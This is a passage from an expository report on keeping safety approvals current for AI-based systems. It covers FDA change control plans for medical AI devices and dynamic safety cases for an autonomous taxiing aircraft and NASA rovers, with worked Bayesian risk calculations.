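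One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data so that it gives fewer false alarms. The manufacturer must show that the new version significantly reduces false alarms and that its sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, is no more than a set margin below the original device's.

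The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original sensitivity is 90 percent and the margin is 2 percentage points, so the manufacturer has to show that the retrained model's sensitivity is above 88 percent. It tests the model on 1,000 episodes of instability. The model passes if it detects 900, because the 95 percent confidence interval then runs from about 88.1 to 91.9 percent, but fails if it detects 890, because the interval then starts at about 87.1 percent. Once the model passes on both measures, the manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users, records the change and releases the new version without asking the FDA again.

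It matters that the margin starts from the original device. If each version only had to come within 2 points of the one before, five updates could all pass and still lower sensitivity from 90 to 80 percent, much like practical drift. The FDA asks manufacturers to test each new version against both the original and the latest one.

In the excluded case, the manufacturer retrains the same model, finds that it can now predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. Although the device has probably improved, the FDA would require a new submission because the approved plan contains no methods for testing predictions and so can't support the new claim.

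Other examples in the guidance follow the same logic.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Running on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specification | Using a heat-sensing camera, or offering the software directly to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
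| Software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Retraining to detect more misplaced tubes | Adding the detection of collapsed lungs |

The ventilator example shows that the manufacturer must make and test even a listed change as promised. The FDA says that a device whose manufacturer departs from its plan would generally be "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell across state lines. The agency can respond by seizing devices or seeking an injunction.

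At least one manufacturer has described a real update made this way, in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The update was to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also checked that the new version was not worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

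TaxiNet's developers could have used similar rules. One version became worse overall after extra training on runway intersections. A protocol that compared each new version with the last would have blocked that version, even if it handled intersections better.

### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have used the option so far. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found 794, of which 43 (5.4 percent) had an authorised plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The public records for 72 percent of those plans mentioned all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, a plan for notifying users and an impact assessment.

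The figure is low partly because the final guidance appeared only in December 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that 22 of the 34 radiology AI devices with plans were cleared in 2025. Across all medical fields, the review counted 170 devices with plans up to April 2026, but that total seems to include devices without AI, so it is not comparable with the 43. The FDA's database did not match its summaries of individual devices for nine of the 34 radiology devices, so such counts are best treated as approximate.

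Some manufacturers may not intend to make significant changes. Dabek and colleagues also suspect barriers that nobody has yet identified, and they call the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity to improve devices.

### Changes that nobody submits

A predetermined change plan deals well with changes that the manufacturer intends to make to its product, but the manufacturer has to be able to predict them. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) discuss a European Commission proposal of December 2025 to add such plans to EU medical device law. They point out that developers of innovative AI devices often cannot predict changes when applying for approval, and conclude that the proposal would help with anticipated changes but not with models that adapt in open-ended ways.

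A bigger gap in the approach is that two of the five ways an argument becomes outdated involve no change to the product. A hospital may begin to treat older patients or buy a different scanner, or researchers may discover a weakness that the device always had. In both cases, the manufacturer has no modification to submit for approval. Freyer and colleagues note that shifts in patients, clinical practice and measurement gradually make a model less accurate even though its parameters stay fixed.

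Relaxed safeguards fall into the gap for a different reason. A hospital that tells its staff to wait for a second alarm before responding has changed how the device works in practice, much as the airline did with its later failover, but the manufacturer may never hear of the change.

A well-written plan could cover some drift. The FDA suggests that a shift in the incoming data could be the trigger for a manufacturer to retrain its model under the plan. The radiology review found no such triggers and no continuous monitoring of performance in the public summaries of the 34 devices. Manufacturers may have put them in the confidential parts of their plans, but hospitals and patients cannot check.

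The manufacturer also makes the first judgement about whether a change fits its plan. The FDA encourages manufacturers to ask when they are unsure. The FAA depends on aircraft manufacturers in much the same way. Fixing the configuration makes it clear which changes are unapproved, but somebody still has to notice them.

### When re-approval discourages safety fixes

Burdensome re-approval can also make a system less safe. Suppose an airline's taxiing network has trouble with afternoon shadows, and its developers fix this by retraining it. If approving the new network takes a year, the airline must until then either stop taxiing automatically on sunny afternoons or keep using the old network, which it knows is worse. The developers may also decide that a small improvement is not worth an application.

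Freyer and colleagues report that this happens with medical devices in Europe, where an update may count as a significant change and require a new conformity assessment. They say the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell devices with a static model. One of them works for Philips, a manufacturer with an interest in lighter rules, but the claim is consistent with manufacturers' incentive to avoid reassessment.

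The AI Act may add to the problem. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, a provider that significantly changes a system's design after the relevant date must comply in full with the high-risk rules, including conformity assessment. Systems already on the market by then can otherwise avoid those rules. Providers therefore have a reason to leave an old design alone, even when a redesign would make it safer.

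Safety fixes should still be reviewed despite these burdens. Boeing's stronger MCAS and TaxiNet's extra training both began as fixes. People who make a change to remove one hazard tend to concentrate on that hazard, and an independent reviewer is more likely to ask what else the change does. It is better to make the review proportionate to the change, which is roughly the purpose of predetermined plans.

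### Monitoring after approval

Defenders of fixed approval can reply that in-service monitoring, not approval, is meant to detect drift. On this view, the approved argument stays as it is while the manufacturer watches for signs that it no longer holds, investigates any that appear and, where necessary, applies for approval of a change.

Locherer and colleagues describe a safety performance indicator for a machine that detects people nearby. The indicator could record a breach whenever the detector misses a person in more than five successive camera frames. Engineers would then look for the cause and update the system. Because the indicator tests a particular claim in the safety argument, they could start with that claim. The FDA likewise expects manufacturers to monitor devices as they change, and suggests that manufacturers consider when to return users to an earlier version.

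The reply is good in principle, but it depends on what the monitoring can detect. In medicine, much of the existing monitoring relies on reports of individual harmful events. *AEGIS* (2026) argues that the FDA's database of these reports cannot capture gradual degradation, because a slow loss of accuracy is not a reportable event.

If the intensive-care software's sensitivity falls from 90 to 85 percent, the software misses 150 of every 1,000 unstable patients instead of 100. No single miss looks different from the ones that the approved argument already allowed for. To notice the extra 50, someone has to count the misses and know how many patients became unstable. The FDA suggests that manufacturers explain how they will track diagnostic errors that do not qualify as adverse events. This would help, but the suggestion appears in guidance for the small minority of devices with a change plan.

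Even good monitoring doesn't settle what to do with its results. Suppose runway surveys show that something hides the markings in one taxi operation in five, rather than one in twenty. If the safeguards fail once in 50,000 times, the expected rate of excursions is four per million operations, which is four times the target. Under a strict reading of the traditional position, the aircraft must stop taxiing itself until the authority has approved a new safety case. That is reasonable for a breach of this size, but applying the same rule to every small discrepancy would give airlines a strong reason not to survey their runways.

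## Revising the argument between missions

Under a strict re-approval rule, every discrepancy that monitoring reveals is a reason to stop operating. Under a more flexible approach, people can revise the safety argument after approval, but only deliberately and at set times. The airline runs the taxiing aircraft under the current version of the argument, collects data, and revises the argument while the aircraft is not operating.

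In 2020, Asaadi and colleagues proposed revising the structured argument between missions, at well-defined points. A mission is one bounded period of operation, such as a taxi run. They accept that the argument could in principle change while the system runs, but they think revising it between missions makes more sense because its main role is to convince people.

The software that decides whether the aircraft should slow down or stop needs updates to the argument in a form it can compute with, rather than as a diagram of claims and reasons. This could be a statement in formal logic or a running estimate of the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline.

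This division also has practical benefits. Reviewers can only judge an argument that stays the same long enough for them to read it, and accident investigators need to know which version was in force on a given day. The weakness is that conditions can change during a mission. If snow covers the markings halfway through a taxi run, the next review will come too late, so something else has to protect the aircraft until then.

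The proposal also depends on knowing what convinces the people who evaluate safety cases. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Ewen Denney, one of its authors, admitted that he and his colleague Ganesh Pai had written safety cases but had no experience evaluating them, and said, "We need insight from decision makers."

### An inner loop and an outer loop

In slides from 2023, Denney and colleagues describe two loops. In the inner loop, software estimates the current risk from live data during a mission and can trigger a response, such as stopping the aircraft. In the outer loop, people use the accumulated data between missions to revise the risk assessment and, where necessary, the safety case.

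The outer loop can draw on much more data. Denney and Pai describe it as covering many taxi operations, possibly by a whole fleet, and their measurements can come from the latest mission or from every mission in the system's life. The extra data matters because one taxi run provides almost no evidence of how reliable a safeguard is.

Their aim is fairly conservative. They want continued, justified confidence that the system's risk is consistent with the approved baseline, and they still expect the safety case to cover the worst credible effects. They criticise other versions of dynamic assurance that trade safety against performance from moment to moment, because practical drift can begin with such trades.

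Denney and Pai point out that earlier methods, including some of their own, used monitoring to find the parts of an argument that might no longer hold, but left it unclear how much the risk had changed. An operator who learns that a claim about failover is in doubt still doesn't know whether to change a setting or ground the fleet. Denney and Pai's 2024 method tries to estimate the change in risk by feeding the measurements into the risk model behind the bow-tie diagram.

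### Updating the failover

The method starts with perception failover, which worked in 24 of 32 flight tests. Denney and Pai model its integrity with a beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability. They use Beta(24, 8), for 24 successes and 8 failures, which has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.075.

After approval, the operator sets the failover to act later, to save time on the runway. Over the next ten taxi operations, the failover fails four times. Bayes' theorem combines the old distribution with the new data by multiplying them. If *p* is the probability that the failover works, then, leaving out constants:

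- the flight tests contribute *p*²³(1 − *p*)⁷, which is the formula for Beta(24, 8)
- six successes and four failures contribute *p*⁶(1 − *p*)⁴
- the product is *p*²⁹(1 − *p*)¹¹, which is the formula for Beta(30, 12)

The engineer only has to add the new successes and failures to the old ones. The new mean is 30/42, or 0.714, and the standard deviation is about 0.069.

Denney and Pai insist that the definition of a failure stay the same when the operator relaxes the barrier. A disengagement that comes later than the approved limit counts as a failure even if it meets the operator's new limit. Otherwise, the operator could relax the barrier, redefine success to match, and record no failures.

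The data in the example are weak evidence that the failover has become worse, so the update moves the estimate only slightly. If the failover still worked three times in four, it would have about a 22 percent chance of failing at least four times in ten attempts.

The same caution makes the method slow to respond when the barrier really has deteriorated. If the relaxed failover worked only 60 percent of the time, the estimate would typically take another 54 uses to fall to 0.65, because the 32 flight tests would still count in full. Herd and Heinemann (2026) deliberately depart from Bayesian updating for this kind of reason in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. In their method, confidence grows gradually while an indicator stays within its threshold and drops immediately after a violation.

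### From the failover to the runway's edge

Denney and Pai next update the probability that something hides the runway markings. They begin with Beta(10, 190), which has a mean of 0.05, equivalent to seeing hidden markings in 10 of 200 operations. The failover acts only when the markings are hidden, so four failures mean the markings were hidden at least four times. They add four occurrences and six non-occurrences, which gives Beta(14, 196) and a mean of 14/210, or 0.0667.

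They then put both new estimates into the risk model. The probability of a runway excursion rises from 1.60 to 2.39 per 100,000 taxi operations. Dividing the new probability by the approved one gives the risk ratio, 1.49. A ratio above 1 means the estimated risk has increased since approval.

The published results imply a simple formula that reproduces both figures closely:

excursion probability ≈ 0.0012 × (probability of hidden markings) × (probability that the failover fails) + 0.000001

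At approval, the formula gives 0.0012 × 0.05 × 0.25 + 0.000001, or 1.6 in 100,000. The 0.0012 is the probability that the remaining barriers also fail, and the 0.000001 covers controller faults. Nearly all of the risk comes from hidden markings.

In the next step, the operator also lets the aircraft stray further from the centreline before emergency braking begins. Denney and Pai suppose that braking now has an integrity of 0.96, which raises the excursion probability to about 2.4 in 10,000. Their totals imply that braking originally had an integrity of about 0.996. The excursion probability rises tenfold because braking now fails 40 times in 1,000 instead of about 4.

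| | At approval | Failover relaxed | Braking relaxed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of hidden markings | 0.05 | 0.0667 | 0.0667 |
| Integrity of the failover | 0.75 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Integrity of emergency braking | about 0.996 | about 0.996 | 0.96 |
| Excursions per 100,000 operations | 1.60 | 2.39 | about 24 |
| Risk ratio against the approved level | 1 | 1.49 | about 15 |
| Risk category | Low | Low | Medium |

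Denney and Pai give the last risk ratio as about 10, which is the new risk relative to the risk after the first change (2.39 in 100,000). But they define the ratio relative to the approved baseline, which makes it 15.

The risk category comes from a five-by-five grid of severity and probability. Each category covers a wide range, so risk can increase by 49 percent without changing the aircraft's category. Denney and Pai take the unchanged category to suggest that relaxing the failover may be acceptably safe, but the risk ratio shows that the risk is rising. An operator who looked only at the category would not see this rise until the second change.

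### What raised the risk

Most of the first increase comes from the update to the probability of hidden markings, although Denney and Pai present it as the effect of relaxing the failover. The formula gives a risk ratio of 1.13 if only the failover's integrity changes and 1.31 if only the probability of hidden markings changes. The two multiply to the published 1.49.

An airline should check which estimates have changed before choosing a remedy, because the right remedy depends on the cause. Restoring the failover's old trigger, for example, would not make the markings easier to see. An airline that saw only the combined figure could spend its effort on the smaller cause.

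The example also counts the ten operations inconsistently. To update the failover, Denney and Pai count ten uses, of which six succeeded. To update the markings, they count only four operations with hidden markings. But if the failover acts only when the markings are hidden, it could have been used only four times.

Either consistent count raises the estimated risk. With ten uses, the estimated probability of hidden markings becomes 20/210, or 0.095, and the risk ratio is about 2.1. With four uses, all of them failures, the failover's estimated integrity falls to 24/36, or 0.67, and the ratio is about 1.7. The error is easy to correct, but it shows that operators need to record how often a barrier had to act as well as how often it failed.

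Denney and Pai suggest tracking the risk ratio over time by fitting a straight line to successive values. A positive slope would indicate drift, and a steeper slope faster drift. This is better than reacting to a single value, although the slope can mislead. If the next two batches of ten operations are exactly like the first, the risk ratio, counted as in the example, rises from 1.49 to 1.95 and then to 2.38. The failover has not worsened since the operator relaxed it, and the markings are hidden no more often than in the first batch. The ratio keeps rising only because new data gradually outweigh the old.

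### An indicator that sounds too often or hardly ever

Denney and Pai set the failover indicator's threshold at two failures in ten taxi operations. They add one standard deviation to the mean, which gives an integrity of 0.8254, and treat eight successes in ten as good enough. This threshold is stricter than the approved baseline, because a failover that works three times in four fails an average of 2.5 times in ten.

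If every operation calls on the failover and its integrity stays at 0.75, the chances of staying within the threshold are:

- no failures: 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056
- one failure: 10 × 0.25 × 0.75⁹ ≈ 0.188
- two failures: 45 × 0.25² × 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.282

These add up to about 0.526, which gives the false-alarm rate of about 47 percent. Even a failover with an integrity of 0.8254 would set off the alarm about a quarter of the time. Engineers who repeatedly investigate such alarms and find nothing wrong are likely to stop taking them seriously.

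The opposite problem arises if the ten operations are ordinary ones, in which the markings are hidden one time in twenty. The failover is then needed only once in every two batches, on average. Even a failover that never worked would breach the threshold in only about 1 percent of batches, because the markings are rarely hidden three or more times in ten operations.

Counting uses of the failover rather than taxi operations would solve the second problem, and a longer count would reduce the first. In a count of 100 uses, a limit of 32 failures would give a false alarm less than 5 percent of the time if the integrity were still 0.75. It would detect a fall to 0.60 about 94 percent of the time.

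Gathering this evidence from normal operations is slow. If the failover acts in one operation in twenty, 100 uses take 2,000 operations in the example's low-visibility, wet-runway conditions. Denney and Pai suppose that a tenth of all taxi operations take place in those conditions, so a fleet that makes 10,000 a year would need about two years. Flight tests or simulations that hide the markings could supply the evidence sooner, provided they resemble real operations.

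### Thresholds that loosen by themselves

The 2023 slides contain a simpler updating rule that doesn't use beta distributions. Engineers use the number of failures in earlier trials to calculate how many to expect in the next batch. If the actual number is no higher, they keep the estimate. If it is higher, they combine the old and new counts and use the result to set the next threshold.

The failover failed in 8 of 32 tests, so the expected number of failures in its next 20 uses is 5. If it fails 8 times instead, the estimated failure probability rises to 16/52, or 0.31, and the threshold for the 20 uses after that becomes 6.

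This rule raises the estimate after a bad batch but does not lower it after a good one. A failover with a constant failure probability of 0.25 would exceed the first threshold about 38 percent of the time, so chance alone would push the estimate upwards. More worryingly, a barrier that performs badly gets a more lenient threshold. The check described in the slides, which puts the new estimate into the risk model and compares the result with the overall target, partly guards against this. But while the total risk stays within that target, the barrier can deteriorate repeatedly and set off fewer alarms each time.

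*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which deals with automated vehicles, recommends investigating the root cause of a breached threshold before any such adjustment. Early in commercial use, the remedy will often be to recalibrate the threshold or the assumptions behind it without changing the argument's structure. This is sensible when a threshold was too strict from the start, as the failover's limit of two in ten was. But recalibrating is also the easiest way to silence an alarm, so the operator should have to justify a looser threshold as carefully as a looser safeguard.

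### The baseline misses its own target

Denney and Pai assume that the approved risk meets the target level of safety, but in their example it does not. Their illustrative target is one excursion per million taxi operations across all conditions, and the baseline is 16 per million.

They also describe a target for the particular conditions in the bow-tie, which is one excursion in 100,000 operations if a tenth of all operations take place in those conditions. The baseline of 1.6 in 100,000 misses this target as well. The target is generous, because one excursion in 100,000 of these operations would use up the whole allowance for a million operations of every kind, leaving none for the other 900,000.

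The example appears to meet its target only because Denney and Pai judge it by risk category. They treat "Low" as acceptable, and 1.6 in 100,000 falls in that category. They say the examples are only illustrative, and the method would work equally well with other numbers. With everything else unchanged, a failover with an integrity of 0.85 would meet the target of one in 100,000.

But an operator could make the same mistake with a real system. A category and a numerical target can lead to different conclusions, and if the safety case does not specify which one takes precedence, people will be tempted to use whichever lets them keep operating.

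### Deciding what to do

The 2023 slides give rules for deciding what to do after engineers revise the risk estimate. The decision depends on whether the causes, the barriers or both have performed worse than expected, and on whether the risk of the accident now exceeds the target.

| What the data show | Risk has risen but is below the target | Risk is above the target |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and barriers are as good as expected or better | The design is incomplete | The design is unsafe: stop operating |
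| Causes are more frequent and barriers fail more often | Accept the risk, or improve the barriers | Stop operating, reassess the risk, and add safeguards or redesign |
| Causes are as expected, but some barriers underperform | Improve those barriers and reallocate the safety targets | Stop operating, reassess the risk, and add safeguards or redesign |
| Causes are more frequent, but barriers are as expected | Accept the risk, or improve the barriers | Reassess the risk, and add safeguards or redesign |

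If the risk has not risen, the data support the original assessment, and the design may be more conservative than necessary.

The first row covers accidents that become more common even though every known cause and barrier behaves as expected. The risk model must be missing something, as a model of TaxiNet would be if it were built without knowledge of the afternoon shadows. Excursions are too rare to reveal this quickly, since a fleet with 10,000 operations a year in these conditions would have one about every six years at the baseline rate. The example's numbers imply that the aircraft strays beyond its permitted distance from the centreline about 4 times in 1,000 operations, so counting those events would test the model much sooner.

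After the operator relaxes the failover, the taxiing aircraft belongs in the second row because the estimates for both the markings and the failover have worsened. The risk category allows the operator to accept the change or improve a barrier. The operator would have to raise the failover's integrity from 0.714 to about 0.81 to bring the risk back to 1.6 in 100,000 while the markings are hidden in 6.67 percent of operations.

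Reallocating the targets would mean setting a stricter one for another barrier. The operator could leave the failover as it is and require emergency braking to fail no more than about 2.7 times in 1,000, instead of 4. This would restore the baseline on paper, but someone would have to show that the brakes can meet the new target. Confirming that rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 1,100 trials without a failure.

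The rules are much stricter under the numerical target. The risk is above the target of one in 100,000, so the aircraft should stop taxiing itself. It should never have started, because the risk was already too high at approval.

"Accept the risk" is the most questionable option in the table. Suppose the authority approved a system with half the risk that the target allows. Under these rules, the system could become up to twice as dangerous through a series of small increases, each acceptable because the total stayed below the target. This would still be practical drift, although the increases would be better recorded. It also fits badly with Denney and Pai's aim of keeping the risk consistent with the approved baseline.

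The slides do not assign this decision to anyone. If the operator makes it, the organisation that gains from the relaxed safeguard also judges whether the extra risk is tolerable. If the authority makes it, the process becomes a form of re-approval, though a better-informed one because the application would include an estimate of how much the risk had changed. Under a sensible compromise, the operator could accept increases up to a risk ratio agreed in advance, measured from the original baseline, and would refer anything larger to the authority.

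### Matching the indicators to the argument

Revising the numbers is not enough if the written argument still says something different. Denney and Pai therefore propose a consistency condition between a safety case's argument and its indicators. It has two parts:

- If an engineer takes the indicators out of the argument and builds a bare argument from them alone, the original must contain everything in the bare version. It may contain further reasoning.
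- If an engineer starts with the indicators, builds the bare argument and takes the indicators out again, the result must be exactly the set that the engineer started with.

The condition requires every indicator to have a place in the argument that explains why it matters, and every measurable part of the argument to have an indicator. The small argument for the taxiing aircraft at the start would fail because nothing measures its assumption that markings are hidden in no more than one operation in twenty. That assumption would need an indicator, such as hidden markings in at most 5 of every 100 operations, and a breach would lead engineers directly to the assumption.

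The argument must also follow the bow-tie. It starts with the claim that the risk of each accident is acceptable and works backwards through the events that lead to that accident, with claims at each step that the barriers work and that the causes are as infrequent as stated. Many existing safety cases are organised differently. The small taxiing argument follows the chain from camera to steering, so its author would have to restructure it before applying the condition.

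The argument can be consistent with the indicators and still be wrong. If nobody has thought of shadows, for example, both can leave them out. Some important claims are also hard to quantify. An airline can easily count obscured markings, but it is less clear how to measure whether camera images in service resemble the ones used in training.

### What remains to be built

Denney and Pai say a complete framework must show how the risk has changed, determine which safeguards an operator may relax without making the system less safe, and identify the changes that the system and its safety case then need. Their paper mainly addresses the first.

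The consistency condition does not yet cover changes to the safety architecture (the arrangement of causes, barriers and consequences shown in the bow-tie), such as replacing a barrier. This is a serious gap because the decision rules call for new safeguards or a redesign when the risk exceeds the target. The method works best for small changes in the performance of existing barriers and is less helpful after a major problem.

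The prototype also ignores most of the uncertainty in its estimates, because it reduces each beta distribution to its mean before calculating the risk of an excursion. If the calculation included the uncertainty about the failover and the markings, and treated the two as independent, the baseline risk would be 1.6 in 100,000 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and the updated risk would be 2.4 in 100,000 with a standard deviation of about 0.8. The increase is about as large as the uncertainty in either figure, so a risk ratio of 1.49 is a reason to collect more data but weak evidence that the aircraft has become more dangerous. Denney and Pai plan to carry the uncertainty through the model.

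They also acknowledge doubts about whether anyone can estimate the probability of very rare accidents. The risk ratio helps a little because the probability that emergency braking fails appears in both the old and the new risk, so it cancels out as long as braking has not changed. An operator can therefore learn that the risk has risen by half without knowing how likely emergency braking is to fail. The decision rules still depend on that probability, though, because they compare the risk itself with the target.

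The example covers one set of conditions, a wet runway at dusk in low visibility. Denney and Pai have not yet combined the results for different conditions into a risk for the whole system. An airline needs that figure because relaxing safeguards on clear days could use up the risk allowed for wet evenings.

There is no full revision procedure yet. It would have to define how engineers should allocate safety targets, derive the indicators, decide when to change a threshold and update the argument after a decision. Some changes are expected to be automatic, and others to become tasks for people. The procedure would also have to fit aviation organisations' existing safety management systems and the different roles of the people who monitor safety.

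The group has built a preliminary version of the measurement system into AdvoCATE, NASA's tool for writing safety cases. It imports data from simulations or sensors, calculates the indicators over many missions, and links each one to the relevant barrier, event, claim or assumption. A table shows in green or red whether each indicator meets its threshold. An engineer can trace a red entry to the affected part of the argument, but still has to work out what to change.

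Work on AdvoCATE has continued since the 2024 paper. In *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance*, a set of slides on the NASA research programme that included the tool, Brat (2025) lists a "dynamic dashboard" and an extension for using safety cases in operation, and names Boeing, the FAA and DARPA among the tool's users. The slides contain no example of an operator revising an approved safety case between missions, or of an authority accepting the revision.

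## Updating the argument during operation

A taxiing aircraft that strays more than 2 metres from the centreline can leave the side of the runway about two seconds later, so a review between missions would come too late to help it. Asaadi and colleagues used roughly that interval to decide how far ahead their software should forecast.

The problem is worse for systems that reconfigure themselves, because they may start using a configuration that nobody has reviewed. For example, an underwater survey vehicle may lose a sensor while out of contact with its operators. Supporters of in-operation updates conclude that software should check the argument against live data and act on the result.

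*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed safety cases designed for continual re-evaluation. In a repeating cycle, engineers identify where the argument is uncertain, monitor data that bear on the uncertainty, analyse the data to update their confidence in the claims, and respond by changing the system or the safety case. For the taxiing aircraft, they might identify the assumption about hidden markings as uncertain, monitor how often the camera loses the line, and stop automatic taxiing in snow after a week in which it loses the line too often.

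That cycle can run slowly, with people doing the analysis, or fast enough to affect the current mission. In the fast version, software could update a number for confidence in a claim, the claim's status (whether it currently holds), or the structure of the argument. The confidence number can change several times a second without anyone rereading the argument. Changing the structure is more serious because it alters the reasons for believing the system is safe.

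### A live probability for the taxiing aircraft

Asaadi and colleagues built a model that estimates the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. It is a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that software updates at each time step as observations arrive. The model divides the width of the runway into nine strips, seven of which lie within the 2-metre limit, and holds a probability for each strip. Every third of a second, the software does the following:

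1. It carries the previous probabilities forward, allowing for how the controller would have steered in response to the neural network's last estimates.
2. It uses the new camera image to revise them. A set of 280 decision trees, trained on images with known positions, converts the image into a probability for each strip.
3. It checks whether the image is unlike those used in training. If so, the image counts for less.
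4. It adds up the probabilities of the seven inner strips.

In one published scenario, the total was about 95 percent. The software can also forecast the next two seconds by repeating the first step without new observations, though the forecast becomes less certain with each repetition.

The claim stops holding when the model estimates at least a 30 percent chance that the aircraft is outside the limit. The software combines this result with a simple estimate of how likely the aircraft is to leave the runway, then commands the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop.

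Asaadi and colleagues tested the Bayesian model in a flight simulator with two versions of the neural network. They compared how well the model and the network's own estimates distinguished positions inside the limit from violations.

| Network and test conditions | Violations detected by the network alone | Violations detected by the Bayesian model | Safe positions accepted by the network alone | Safe positions accepted by the Bayesian model |
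|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network, clear, 7:30 a.m. | 95% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| First network, clear, 10:15 a.m. | 87% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| First network, overcast, 7:30 a.m. | 85% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Second network, overcast, 12:15 p.m. | 1% | 99% | 100% | 80% |
| Second network, clear, 11:45 a.m. | 20% | 80% | 100% | 98% |

The Bayesian model improves on the network most in the conditions where the network performs worst. Under an overcast midday sky, the second network almost always estimated that the aircraft was within the limit, regardless of its actual position. The Bayesian model detected nearly all the violations but also rejected a fifth of the safe positions, which would cause many unnecessary stops in service. Under a clear late-morning sky, the Bayesian model still missed one violation in five.

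These are good results for a fairly simple model, although they come from simulated runs at constant speed. Asaadi and colleagues call themselves "cautiously optimistic" and leave the reliability of the software that runs the model for later work. They also had trouble obtaining enough useful data, even though they built the model from about 37,000 simulated images.

### Confidence that drops after a violation

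The Bayesian network estimates where the aircraft is. A different kind of number expresses confidence in a claim of the safety case. Herd and Heinemann calculate one with subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. With *r* favourable observations and *s* unfavourable ones:

- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
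- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

One example is software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The uncertainty is then increased because the test data may not be representative.

In operation, the indicator covers ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Three violations in ten frames give the indicator a disbelief of 3/12, or 0.25. The update adds the ten frames to the earlier evidence, then moves belief in the claim to disbelief in proportion to the indicator's disbelief.

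If the proportion is 0.25 with no added uncertainty, belief in the claim falls from 0.956 to about 0.72. Adding the ten frames to the test results without a penalty would have lowered it only to 0.955.

Herd and Heinemann ran the method in a driving simulator. In a scenario with violations, belief fell and then slowly recovered, while uncertainty shrank. In one without violations, belief rose gradually. After a short night-time drive, uncertainty was still considerable because there were too few observations.

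The rule works less well over longer periods, because a given number of violations always removes the same share of belief, while each clean set of frames adds less as evidence accumulates. In the example above, the detector would need about 1,300 clean sets in a row to regain its original score. If violations continued at any steady rate, even an acceptably low one, belief would eventually fall towards zero. Herd and Heinemann add extra uncertainty at the start, which makes recovery faster. Discounting old evidence, which they suggest for claims without fresh data, would limit the long-term decline.

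The indicator in their simulation compares the detected cones with the ones that are really there, information that a real car would not have. The method also treats each set of ten frames as independent, although a car passing one badly placed row of cones could produce several bad sets for the same reason. Herd and Heinemann plan to relax that assumption.

### Confidence in words

Many engineers distrust numbers like 0.956 as measures of confidence in an argument. Diemert and Weber (2025) say that existing quantitative methods have seen limited adoption because of problems with interpretation, subjectivity, scalability and trustworthiness. Their alternative, Certus, is a small programming language in which an engineer can express "very high" belief in a claim. Certus represents each phrase as a fuzzy set, which allows a value to belong partly to a category, so "high" has no sharp lower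 cutoff.

The engineer also writes rules for how belief in the lower claims affects the claims above them. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) extends the method to live data by making belief depend on an indicator's value or on whether evidence is available. A rule for the taxiing aircraft could assign high belief to the assumption about markings if they were hidden in no more than 5 of the last 100 operations, and low belief otherwise. Rules can also include defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim.

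Before deployment, people choose how much belief in the top claim is enough to put the system into service. They then set criteria for keeping the system in service, monitor belief as the data change, and decide how to respond if belief falls too low. Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder to excuse a bad result.

Diemert interviewed practitioners about their needs, tested how Certus behaves as arguments grow, and applied it to one case study. This supports the claim that the language works on realistic arguments. Showing whether it leads operators to make safer decisions would need evidence from operation.

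### Monitors on NASA's rovers

A claim's status is simpler than a degree of confidence, because the claim either holds at the moment or does not. One example of how to track it comes from NASA's Troupe project, a fleet of rovers that map their surroundings together. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, by Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, starts from one hazard in the rovers' safety case, a rover being wrong about its own position. The rover could then hit an obstacle, or stay put while it waited for a better estimate.

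The rover's position sensor is noisy, so a filter smooths its readings, but very large errors can distort the filter's output. Two safeguards are meant to remove those errors first, and engineers initially estimated that the safeguards would catch 99 percent of them. Sljivo and colleagues wrote requirements for the safeguards in a restricted form of English that gives each requirement one exact meaning. One requirement was that a critically poor position signal must improve within one second. Software tools turned the requirements into monitoring programs, which ran on the rover and sent results to screens at ground control.

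The published test used one rover. The team left it still on a table for a minute, then moved it around, took it off the table and put it back. One monitor counted invalid position changes, and its alarms coincided with implausible estimates of position and speed. The requirement about poor signals held except during start-up.

This shows that engineers can derive working monitors from a safety case, but the test did not check the 99 percent estimate. To check it, the team would also have had to count the large errors that the safeguards missed, which requires an independent record of the rover's true position. Sljivo and colleagues leave feeding the monitoring data back into the safety case for future work, so an operator who noticed an alarm would still have to work out which claim it affected.

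### Completing a prepared argument

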